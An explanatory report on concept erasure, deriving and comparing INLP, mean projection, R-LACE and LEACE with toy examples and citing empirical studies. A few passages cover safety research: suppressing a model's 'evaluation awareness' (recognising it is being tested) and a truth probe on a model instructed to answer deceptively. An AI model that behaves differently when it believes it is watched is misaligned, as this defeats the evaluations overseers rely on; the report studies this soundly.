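# When Deleting a Subspace Removes Only the Intended Concept

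## What does it mean to delete a concept from a network?

Concept erasure is the removal of a chosen property, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Researchers usually do this by finding the directions in the network's internal states that are associated with the property and subtracting the part of each state that lies along them. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the standard methods, says erasure can improve fairness, for example by preventing a classifier from using race or gender, and interpretability, by showing how a model's behaviour changes when a property is removed. AI developers now do something similar in safety testing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of that model, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations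 of "evaluation awareness", its recognition that it is being tested.

Subtracting the subspace takes one line of arithmetic, but it is much harder to know what we can conclude from it, partly because people use the word "concept" for several different things.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds one list of numbers for each token. That list is called the hidden state. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, but it has far more coordinates than the two or three used in school. The hidden states in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) have between 768 and 5,376 coordinates.

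A network may not store a property in any single coordinate, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product u·x measures how far a state x extends along u, and is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If sentences about women tend to give a larger u·x than sentences about men, then u carries some information about gender. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and more give higher-dimensional subspaces.

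The common tool for finding such directions is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict human-assigned labels from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, and its weights form a vector that gives the direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, turn a probe for C classes into a subspace of C − 1 dimensions, so a two-way label such as singular or plural yields a single line. Because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, they subtract the score of a second probe trained on random labels that stay fixed for each word.

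A reader is anything that uses the network's states after the deletion. A probe is one example, and the network's later layers are another, far more powerful than a probe.

### The projection

The operation at the centre of all this is orthogonal projection:

x' = x − UUᵀx

Here x is the hidden state and x' is the edited one. The columns of the matrix U are the directions to remove, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Uᵀx lists the dot products of x with those directions. Multiplying that list by U gives the part of x that lies inside the subspace, and the subtraction removes it.

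In a toy network whose hidden states have two coordinates, suppose we remove only the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For the state x = (2, 3), u·x = 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, so the part of x along u is 3.6u = (2.16, 2.88). Subtracting it leaves x' = (−0.16, 0.12). Now u·x' = −0.096 + 0.096 = 0. The same holds for every edited state, so a linear probe whose weights point along u gets zero from all of them.

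According to *LEACE*, earlier work favoured orthogonal projection because x' is the nearest point to x with no component along u. The projection is also irreversible. The states (2, 3) and (2.6, 3.8) differ only by a step along u, and both land on (−0.16, 0.12), so nobody can tell from the edited state alone which one it came from.

The procedure is the same with more directions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies this projection to the subspace that separates questions of the form "does A cause B?" from "does B cause A?", then checks whether the model's states still distinguish the two. In many experiments, researchers put the edited state back into the network, run the remaining layers on it, and compare the output with the original. This report calls the whole operation subspace deletion.

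### Label, trace and feature

When someone says that a deletion removed "gender", the word could refer to any of three things.

One sense of "concept" is a human label. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), the input to an erasure method is a dataset of hidden states, each paired with a label, and the labels represent the concept. The method receives no other information about the concept, whether it is gender or a grammatical property. Definitions that go beyond labels tend to be loose. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a concept is hard to define precisely, and describe it as a group of features, examples or words that people can recognise as sharing a property and that can be localised inside the model.

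The label also has a statistical trace, which is the pattern of differences between the states of examples with different labels. Probes detect this trace, so Wang and colleagues call their probe subspaces operational definitions of concepts, meaning directions that can be used to extract the information. Projection methods also assume that all the information about the concept lies within some subspace, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) states explicitly.

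Finally, a feature is a property that the network represents and uses to compute its output. It does not have to match any label people have thought of.

A subspace labelled with one concept may actually encode another. For example, a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones may have learned to recognise tests, or only the usual layout of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) addresses this by changing the surface form of prompts while preserving their meaning, and by giving casual requests benchmark formatting and benchmark questions casual formatting.

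More often the gap is between trace and feature. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 16,384 directions. They ranked the entries by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 entries. Subtracting shared entries flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many they subtracted. Subtracting entries that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and subtracting random entries flipped 1 per cent.

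The contrast is smaller in the robustness checks (10.5 against 5.9 per cent, averaged over five resamplings), and the result comes from one probe on one model. Still, removing the probe-only entries shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a researcher who judged the two removals by the probe would have rated the less consequential one more successful.

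In other networks too, how easily a concept can be decoded doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear method could often recover a word's category, but the directions it found had only weak control over the model's word predictions. In two Llama models, the directions did relatively well at both. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer states changed the predicted count, even though probes could extract little about the count from those states.

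Deleting a subspace acts on the trace. Researchers collect labelled examples, record the network's states on them, find the directions associated with the label, and project those directions out. None of these steps requires checking what later layers do with the directions. Yet the claims people care about are mostly about the feature, such as that the network no longer uses gender or that it had relied on grammar.

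*LEACE* argues that a model cannot use a concept if its states hold no information about it. If the model's output depends on a concept, the output must carry information about that concept, and it cannot carry more than the states that produced it. This reasoning is sound, but in practice erasers remove only the information that some family of classifiers can extract. That family is most often linear, in which case the condition is called linear guardedness. The argument then holds only if the family is expressive enough relative to the model. The later layers of a deep network are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that linear classifiers cannot extract.

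A recent safety experiment shows how easily one can mistake a trace for a feature. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity changes when a reasoning model remarks that it may be in a test. Fixing 5,000 of them at their ordinary average, an operation related to projection, cut the rate of such remarks from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell as well. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this drop, and refusals also fell in runs that contained no such remark, so the drop is weak evidence that the model had been refusing because it thought someone was testing it. The neurons' output weights had components along a direction associated with refusal. Preserving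 that component during the intervention restored about half of the lost refusals, so about half of the drop came from removing part of refusal itself rather than evaluation awareness.

### What a clean deletion requires

A clean deletion must remove the target concept, preserve everything else, and keep the target from coming back.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the first two requirements completeness and selectivity. They test both on the language model BERT, which has to fill in the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The grammatical number of "boy" determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock", and the number of "keys" is irrelevant. The experimenters edit the hidden state to remove the number of the subject, then apply new probes trained on separate data. If the removal is complete, the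 probe for the subject splits its prediction evenly between singular and plural, and if it is also selective, the probe for "keys" gives the same answer as before. They score each method by the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, because otherwise an edit that changes nothing could score well for being perfectly selective. No method they tried achieved both at once, and methods that remove a property did far worse than methods that replace its value with the opposite one.

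Preservation is the difficult requirement, because nobody can list "everything else". In the toy example, suppose another reader relies on the first coordinate alone. It gets 2 before the deletion and −0.16 afterwards. This collateral damage occurs because the reader's direction is not at right angles to u. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) prevents such damage to named concepts by deriving the smallest edit that brings one concept's score to zero while holding their scores fixed. In the toy case that edit gives (2, −1.5), which preserves the first coordinate but moves the state by 4.5 units instead of 3.6. The edit protects only the concepts that someone has named. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measurements. When they erase gender from biographies, they check that profession is still readable, and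 they say that such a check covers the control concepts they chose and not the full content of the state.

The component that projection removes cannot be recovered from the edited state alone, but the network can produce it again because the edit leaves the weights unchanged. For methods that do change the weights, the test is further training. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes a measure from earlier work, which counts the rounds of training before the supposedly erased concept returns. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) report that after relearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regained 70 to 76 per cent accuracy on erased topics when they used earlier methods, and 35 per cent when they also edited the vectors through which tokens enter the model.

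### Five claims that deletions support

Researchers and developers use deletions as evidence for claims of quite different strength:

1. A linear reader cannot predict the concept. Example: after the edit, no linear classifier can tell from BERT's embeddings whether a biography describes a man or a woman better than a constant guess would.
2. A downstream system does not use the concept. Example: a program that sorts those biographies by profession no longer takes gender into account.
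3. The network relied on the concept. Example: BERT gets worse at predicting words once part of speech is missing from its states, so it must have been using part of speech.
4. A behaviour is gone. Example: a reasoning model stops remarking that it may be in a test.
5. A capability is gone, and nobody can easily restore it. Example: a chatbot can no longer answer questions about guns, even after someone trains it further.

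Only the claim about linear readers concerns the trace alone. The claim about reliance treats the deletion as an experiment and the damage as the result. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the reasoning that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should hurt its performance on that task. A drop in performance alone is not enough, because removing anything might cause one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out further checks. The property must originally be present in the states, the drop must exceed the one caused by removing the same amount of random information, and restoring the property should bring performance close to its old level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even then, the inference assumes the erasure removed only the target information.

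The difference between a missing behaviour and a missing capability is easiest to see in a very small network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained one to report which of 16 attributes an input contained, then trained it to stop reporting one of them. In the version where two attributes shared a single axis and the encoder stayed fixed, the output for the suppressed attribute nearly vanished. Its score for distinguishing inputs with the attribute from inputs without it was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers restored just one number, the constant added to that output, to its earlier value, the score rose to 0.815.

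## How do erasure methods choose which directions to remove?

Projecting a direction out of a hidden state takes the same arithmetic for any direction, but erasure methods differ in how they use labelled examples to choose one. A poor choice can leave the concept readable or remove much more than necessary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), mean projection, R-LACE and LEACE cover the main ideas.

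The methods are easier to compare on the same small dataset. Each example has a label z and a hidden state with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The label and x₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 equally often. The other coordinate is x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.6z. The four equally common states (x₁, x₂) are therefore (1.4, 1) and (−0.2, −1) with label +1, and (0.2, 1) and (−1.4, −1) with label −1. Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only x₁ covaries with the label.

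### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, which takes its directions from probes. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the states, and call its weight vector w.
2. Project every state onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. The classifier now computes the same score for every example.
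3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected states, project out its weights as well, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the commonest label.

The weight vectors from different rounds are orthogonal, so the rounds together amount to one orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

Removing one probe's direction is rarely enough, because the weights that best predict a label usually don't point along the difference between the classes. In the toy dataset, a least-squares probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ cancels the part of x₁ unrelated to the label and leaves exactly 0.6z. Projecting out (1, −0.8) disables this probe, but the class means only move from (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0) to about (0.23, 0.29) and (−0.23, −0.29). They still differ, so a second probe can use that difference to predict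 the label. Removing the second probe's direction removes the only dimension left, and every state becomes (0, 0).

### Mean projection

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removes the difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋, without using a probe. Finding this direction takes two averages and a subtraction. A concept with n classes needs n − 1 such projections. In the toy dataset the difference is (1.2, 0), so the method changes every state from (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which moves both class means to the origin.

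Haghighatkhah and colleagues object to how INLP weighs examples when choosing a direction. INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. The points at the edge of the gap determine the boundary, and points deep inside a class barely matter. Two datasets with the same outline but different interiors can therefore yield the same direction, and projecting it out may mix the classes thoroughly in one dataset and hardly at all in the other. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead use class means, which depend on every point, though a few outliers can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class. They also propose a version based on the Tukey median, a many-dimensional analogue of the ordinary median, and prove a worst-case guarantee for it. Computing this median exactly takes too much computation for states with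 hundreds of coordinates.

On word vectors labelled by gender, a single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, and INLP took 14 rounds to match it. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of a sample of words, while INLP's full 35 rounds changed 43.

The extra rounds seemed to improve the vectors in one way, raising their agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, agreement rose to 0.478 on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender.

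### Adversarial erasure

INLP finds the best classifier, removes its direction, and only then discovers what the next classifier can do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, build the next classifier into the problem from the start. They pose a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ loss(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

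The aim is to find a projection that leaves even the best classifier with a high loss. For squared error, this problem has an exact solution. With centred data, the direction to remove is Xᵀz, where the rows of X are the states and z is the list of labels. This vector is proportional to the covariance between states and label, and for a two-valued label it is also the direction of the mean difference. The best least-squares probe instead has weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz. The extra factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ adjusts for correlations among the coordinates, which tilted the toy probe from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8).

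For classification losses, no formula gives the solution, so it has to be found by gradient steps. The set of projection matrices is awkward to search this way because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") enlarges the set to include all such averages. This larger set, called the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm takes a step that improves the classifier, then a step that changes the matrix P to make the classifier worse, and then moves P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the final matrix is close to a projection.

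R-LACE brought a linear gender classifier to roughly chance by removing one direction, while INLP had not done so after removing 20. The number of rounds INLP takes therefore does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. The INLP paper had mistakenly concluded from the method's many rounds that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors.

### When do the states guard a concept?

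Mean projection and the exact solution of the squared-error game give the same direction because both satisfy a condition that *LEACE* proved necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness.

The states linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A linear predictor computes a score w·x + b from a state x, and a loss assigns a penalty to that score given the true label. The loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) are convex.

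This holds exactly when all classes have the same mean state, which is the same as zero covariance between states and labels. For two classes, the proof takes three steps:

1. Equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. If a share p of the examples has label +1, then Cov(x, z) = 2p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋). Both labels occur, so 2p(1 − p) is positive, and the covariance vanishes only when the means coincide. In the toy dataset it is 2 × ¼ × (1.2, 0) = (0.6, 0).
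2. If the means are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant. Take any linear predictor and replace each score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss. The two class averages are w·μ₊ + b and w·μ₋ + b, which are now the same number. A constant score therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.
3. If the covariance is not zero, some linear predictor beats every constant. Under squared error the best constant is the average label, with loss Var(z). Add a small tilt, εw·(x − μ), where μ is the overall mean state. The loss becomes Var(z) − 2ε Cov(w·x, z) + ε² Var(w·x). Choose w to be the covariance vector itself, which makes Cov(w·x, z) positive. For small enough ε the middle term outweighs the last, and the loss falls below Var(z).

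With more than two classes, the argument applies separately to a yes-or-no label for each class. The *LEACE* proof uses cross-entropy in the third step, so it shows that a concept is fully guarded if no linear predictor can beat a constant predictor on that loss alone.

The definition is based on losses, while *Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, and a concept can be guarded in the first sense but not the second. Suppose a single coordinate takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one class and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the other. Both means are zero, so the concept is guarded under the loss-based definition, and a logistic or least-squares probe fitted to these eight examples achieves no lower loss than a constant prediction. Yet the rule "positive means the first class" classifies six of the eight correctly.

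Papers appear to disagree about whether mean projection guards a concept because they measure guarding differently. Haghighatkhah and colleagues count misclassified points and warn that outliers can make mean projection guard poorly. *LEACE* uses convex loss and proves that mean projection always guards. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still help rank examples by class when the class means are equal.

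The condition also determines which linear edits work. Suppose an edit replaces the state x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The covariance of the edited state with the label z is P·Cov(x, z), so the edit guards the concept if and only if P sends Cov(x, z) to zero. The condition places no other constraint on P.

### Deriving LEACE

Among all the edits that send the covariance vector to zero, LEACE picks the one that minimizes the average squared distance between x and its edited version. The derivation is easiest for states with mean zero. Let Σ be their covariance matrix.

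1. Whiten. Multiply each state by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance vector becomes W·Cov(x, z). Rotate the axes so that the first one points along it. The first whitened coordinate, y₁, now carries all the covariance with the label and the others carry none.
2. Project. Every original coordinate is a weighted sum a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, and its edited version is another weighted sum b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + …. Guarding the concept requires b₁ = 0. Because the y's are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared change is (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …, which is smallest when all the other weights stay as they were. So the best edit drops y₁ and touches nothing else.
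3. Unwhiten. Multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates.
4. Restore the mean. If the states have mean μ, apply the steps to x − μ and add μ back, so that the average state stays where it was.

In one line, with Q as the orthogonal projection onto the direction W·Cov(x, z):

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

When there are several classes, Q covers several directions. If the states have no variance in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹. The second step minimises the change in each coordinate separately, so the result doesn't depend on how the coordinates are weighted against each other. The computation needs only averages and covariances, and in the *LEACE* experiments on BERT it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

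For a two-valued concept the formula simplifies. Write δ for the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the mean difference δ from x. The multiple depends on the dot product of x − μ with Σ⁻¹δ, which is the weight direction of the least-squares probe. In its first round, INLP with such a probe uses Σ⁻¹δ for both the amount and the direction of subtraction, while mean projection uses δ for both.

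A projection is orthogonal when it measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE generally uses two different directions, so it is an oblique projection. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it does not move states perpendicularly into the remaining subspace. The nearest-point argument for orthogonal projection fails here because linear guardedness allows edited states to keep a component along the removed direction, as long as that component no longer covaries with the label.

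### The worked example

The whitening matrix for the toy dataset has 1.491 on its diagonal and −0.745 off it, so it maps the state (1.4, 1) to (1.342, 0.447). It maps the covariance vector (0.6, 0) to (0.894, −0.447), which has length 1. The dot product of the two whitened vectors is also 1, so the projection subtracts (0.894, −0.447) from the whitened state, which leaves (0.447, 0.894). Unwhitening gives (0.8, 1).

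LEACE maps each state (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). This changes x₁ by x₁ − 0.8x₂ = 0.6z, so the squared change is 0.36 for every state. Orthogonal deletion discards all of x₁, while LEACE discards only the part that cannot be predicted from x₂, which here is exactly the label's contribution.

| Method | Measures along | Subtracts along | Edited state | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.8) | class means still differ | 0.22 |
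| INLP, two rounds | both dimensions | both dimensions | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| LEACE | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.36 |

Oblique projection can make a state longer, which orthogonal projection never does. For example, LEACE moves (0.2, 1) to (0.8, 1). *LEACE* reports that when the method was applied at every layer, the states at certain layers of some language models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. To prevent this, the paper blends the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one, using just enough of the orthogonal matrix to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still guards the concept because both matrices send the covariance vector to zero.

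### Single-direction ablation as a special case

Much work on steering language models uses a simpler method. Researchers average the hidden states on inputs that have the concept and on inputs that lack it, take the difference δ between the two averages, scale it to a vector s of length 1, and replace each state x with x − (x·s)s. This is the same as mean projection. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that it is also the same as LEACE if the states are centred and white, meaning that their mean μ is zero and their covariance matrix Σ is the identity. In that case, the LEACE formula for a two-valued concept reduces to x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ), which equals x − (x·s)s.

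The two conditions concern the size of the edit. Ablating the mean difference δ makes the class means equal whatever the covariance Σ, so the concept is always linearly guarded. On ordinary data, though, the ablation is not the smallest edit that achieves this. In the toy dataset, its edit has size 1, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. The data don't have to be fully whitened for the two methods to agree. On centred data, they agree if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because Σ⁻¹δ then points along δ.

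Centring can matter just as much. Suppose the states of one class average 10.6 along s and those of the other average 9.4. Ablation sets this component to 0 for every state, while LEACE keeps its average at 10. A later layer that has only received values near 10 may work poorly when it receives 0, even though both methods remove the information about the concept equally well.

Gaintseva and colleagues also show that when the edit follows a linear layer, one can multiply it into that layer's weights. The edited model then runs as fast as the original.

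### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues state this limit for INLP, and it also applies to LEACE, because two classes can have the same mean but differently shaped distributions, which a nonlinear classifier can tell apart.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the means and covariances. A linear probe trained to its optimum on those same examples must perform at chance, so that result confirms the calculation was done correctly but is no evidence about new data. Even on the fitting data, the guarantee applies to the whole set and not to each group within it. *Null It Out* gives the example of biographies whose representations hide gender overall but reveal it among the nurses, and therefore trains each INLP classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

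A direction estimated from a small sample can remove the difference between classes in that sample but leave most of it in new examples. Suppose the states have 768 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and the true class means lie 1.2 apart. With 50 examples of each class, the estimated difference is off by about 0.2 in every coordinate, which gives an error vector of length 5.5, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. Projecting it out makes the sample means exactly equal but leaves about 98 per cent of the true difference in new examples. With 5,000 examples of each class, about 42 per cent remains. Real states have correlated coordinates, so the figures will differ. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples to estimate the covariance between the states and each concept, and 50,000 to estimate the covariance of the states. The *LEACE* experiments on language models used about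 4.2 million tokens.

Finally, the labels have to be right, although some mistakes do less harm than others. If 10 per cent of the labels in a balanced dataset flip at random, the mean difference shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, whereas systematic errors change its direction. In INLP's experiment on word vectors, the labels came from the vectors themselves, with each word counted as male-biased or female-biased according to its position along the line from "she" to "he". The method therefore erased whatever goes with that position, which need not be the same as gender.

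### What "smallest change" leaves out

LEACE makes the smallest edit as measured by average squared distance, but that edit may still affect other concepts, because squared distance doesn't measure what the variation in a state means or whether anything uses it.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the damage directly. They score how well a probe recovers a second concept relative to a constant guess, erase the first concept with LEACE, and compute the fraction of the score that is lost. Suppose the second concept in the toy dataset is the value of x₁. A linear probe recovers it perfectly before the edit. Afterwards, the best available guess is 0.8x₂, which explains 64 per cent of the variance of x₁, so 36 per cent of the score is lost.

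Mean projection loses the same 36 per cent as LEACE, even though its edit was almost three times as large. It leaves (0, x₂), and a probe trained on those states can still compute 0.8x₂. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that this holds generally. If two projections send the same directions to zero, a linear model trained afresh on the edited states makes the same predictions after either one, provided that its training loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. Under those conditions, LEACE's smaller edit preserves no more linear information than mean projection does.

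LEACE's smaller edit helps components that aren't retrained, such as the later layers of a network. A fixed component that reads x₁ gets 0.8x₂ after LEACE and nothing after mean projection. But Holstege and colleagues point out that even for fixed components, a small average distance between the original and edited states is only a rough proxy for preserving the information they use. Their method adds a second constraint that keeps the covariance between the states and a chosen task label unchanged.

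The smallest edit that erases a concept sometimes erases the entire state. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which the concept to erase is itself an entire embedding, a vector of numbers from another source. The matrix of covariances between that vector and the states is invertible, so every direction in the states covaries with the concept. LEACE therefore maps every state to zero, even though the covariances in some directions are small.

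## What if the concept is correlated with something worth keeping?

In real data, the concept someone wants to erase is often correlated with something they want to keep. For example, men and women are unevenly spread across professions, so a person's profession helps predict their gender. The hidden states and concept labels given to an erasure method do not separate differences due to gender from those due to profession, so the method may remove both.

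### How a probe picks up the task

Even a well-trained probe can rely on profession when some coordinates of the states clearly encode gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this kind of failure can happen even under ideal conditions. In their setting, some coordinates depend only on the concept, the others depend only on the task, and the concept coordinates alone predict the concept label perfectly. A max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, can still put weight on the task coordinates.

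It does so because the extra weight widens the margin, even though accuracy is already perfect. Suppose each state has a profession coordinate t and a gender coordinate c. The states (t, c) of one gender are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 3), and those of the other are the same points with both signs reversed. A probe that uses only c classifies all six correctly, with the nearest states at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights (1, 2) also classifies all six correctly, but its nearest states are at distance 1.12. The weight on t helps because profession and gender agree in the two states nearest the boundary. They disagree in (−0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), but those states remain farther from the boundary.

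INLP then projects out the direction (1, 2), which changes the profession coordinate from t to 0.8t − 0.4c. A task classifier that used only the profession coordinate now responds to gender as well. For example, the states (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −3) belong to people in the same profession, but their profession coordinates become −0.4 and 1.6. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo it. If the probe relies only on the task coordinates, the first projection damages the task without changing the concept.

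### Erasing a concept that the classifier does not use

To see whether this happens in trained networks, Kumar and colleagues built task classifiers that had no reason to use the concept. In MultiNLI, one of their datasets, the task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained the language model RoBERTa and a linear classifier only on pairs without negation words, froze both, and ran INLP to erase negation. The classifier had never needed negation, so its accuracy should have stayed the same.

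They repeated the test with different levels of correlation in INLP's training data, measured by how often the task label and the concept label agreed. At 50 per cent agreement, or no correlation, the classifier's accuracy did not collapse. At every higher level, it eventually fell to chance. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent at every level of correlation above zero.

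The collapse happens because INLP continues until a new probe does no better than guessing. If the two labels agree on 80 per cent of examples, a probe that detects only the task label predicts the concept 80 per cent of the time, so INLP cannot stop until the task information is gone too. Consistent with this explanation, probe accuracy before the first projection was about 50 per cent on uncorrelated data and rose with the correlation. Training the classifier without negation words does not guarantee that negation had no effect on it, but the uncorrelated run used the same classifier, so the correlation must have caused the collapse.

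Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy begins to drop can leave a classifier that relies more on the concept than it did before erasure. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, so they could change the length directly and measure the effect on the classifier's prediction. With 80 per cent agreement, accuracy dropped after about seven projections. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure. When they retrained the task classifier after every projection, accuracy still fell with prolonged erasure, and stopping early again increased reliance on the concept. These results also undermine experiments such as amnesic probing, which treat a drop in performance as evidence that a model used the concept.

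Kumar and colleagues found related problems with adversarial training, which trains the network itself to defeat a concept probe. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. A probe could reach that accuracy using task information alone, so the accuracy could not be used to tell whether negation was gone, and the task classifier still relied on negation. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it.

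One way to protect the task is to estimate its directions along with those of the concept. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) trains a concept probe and a task probe together and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. The method projects out the task directions it finds and repeats the search, so that the concept direction it finally removes contains as little task information as possible. On image and text benchmarks, it separated the task from the concept better than earlier methods. It assumes that the task and concept subspaces are orthogonal, or at least have orthogonal parts that suffice to predict each. It also gives up linear guardedness, because a linear probe can still use the preserved task information to predict the concept.

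### Why overall and within-class guardedness conflict

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. LEACE uses means and covariances instead of a probe. But He and colleagues prove that any method faces a conflict when the task and the concept are associated, because guardedness can be defined in two ways.

Let W be the task label and Z the concept label, each either 0 or 1. The states guard Z overall if their mean is the same for Z = 0 and Z = 1 across the whole dataset, which is the condition that LEACE enforces. They guard Z within task classes if the two means are equal among examples with W = 0 and also among examples with W = 1. The law of total covariance connects the two conditions:

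Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1. For each task class w, c_w is the covariance between state and concept within the class, ρ_w is the share of the class with Z = 1, and μ_w is the mean state. The first two terms average the covariance within the classes, and the last term comes from the difference between the classes. Going from W = 0 to W = 1 changes the average concept label by ρ₁ − ρ₀ and the average state by μ₁ − μ₀. The variance of W is q(1 − q).

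The equation holds for any states, including edited ones. Suppose the edited states satisfy both conditions.

1. Overall guardedness makes the left side zero.
2. Guardedness within the classes makes c₀ and c₁ zero.
3. The last term must then be zero as well. Both task classes occur, so q(1 − q) is positive, and W and Z are associated, so ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero. Therefore μ₁ = μ₀.

Equal class means are the condition for linear guardedness, applied here to the task instead of the concept. The states satisfy both conditions only if no linear reader can predict the task from them.

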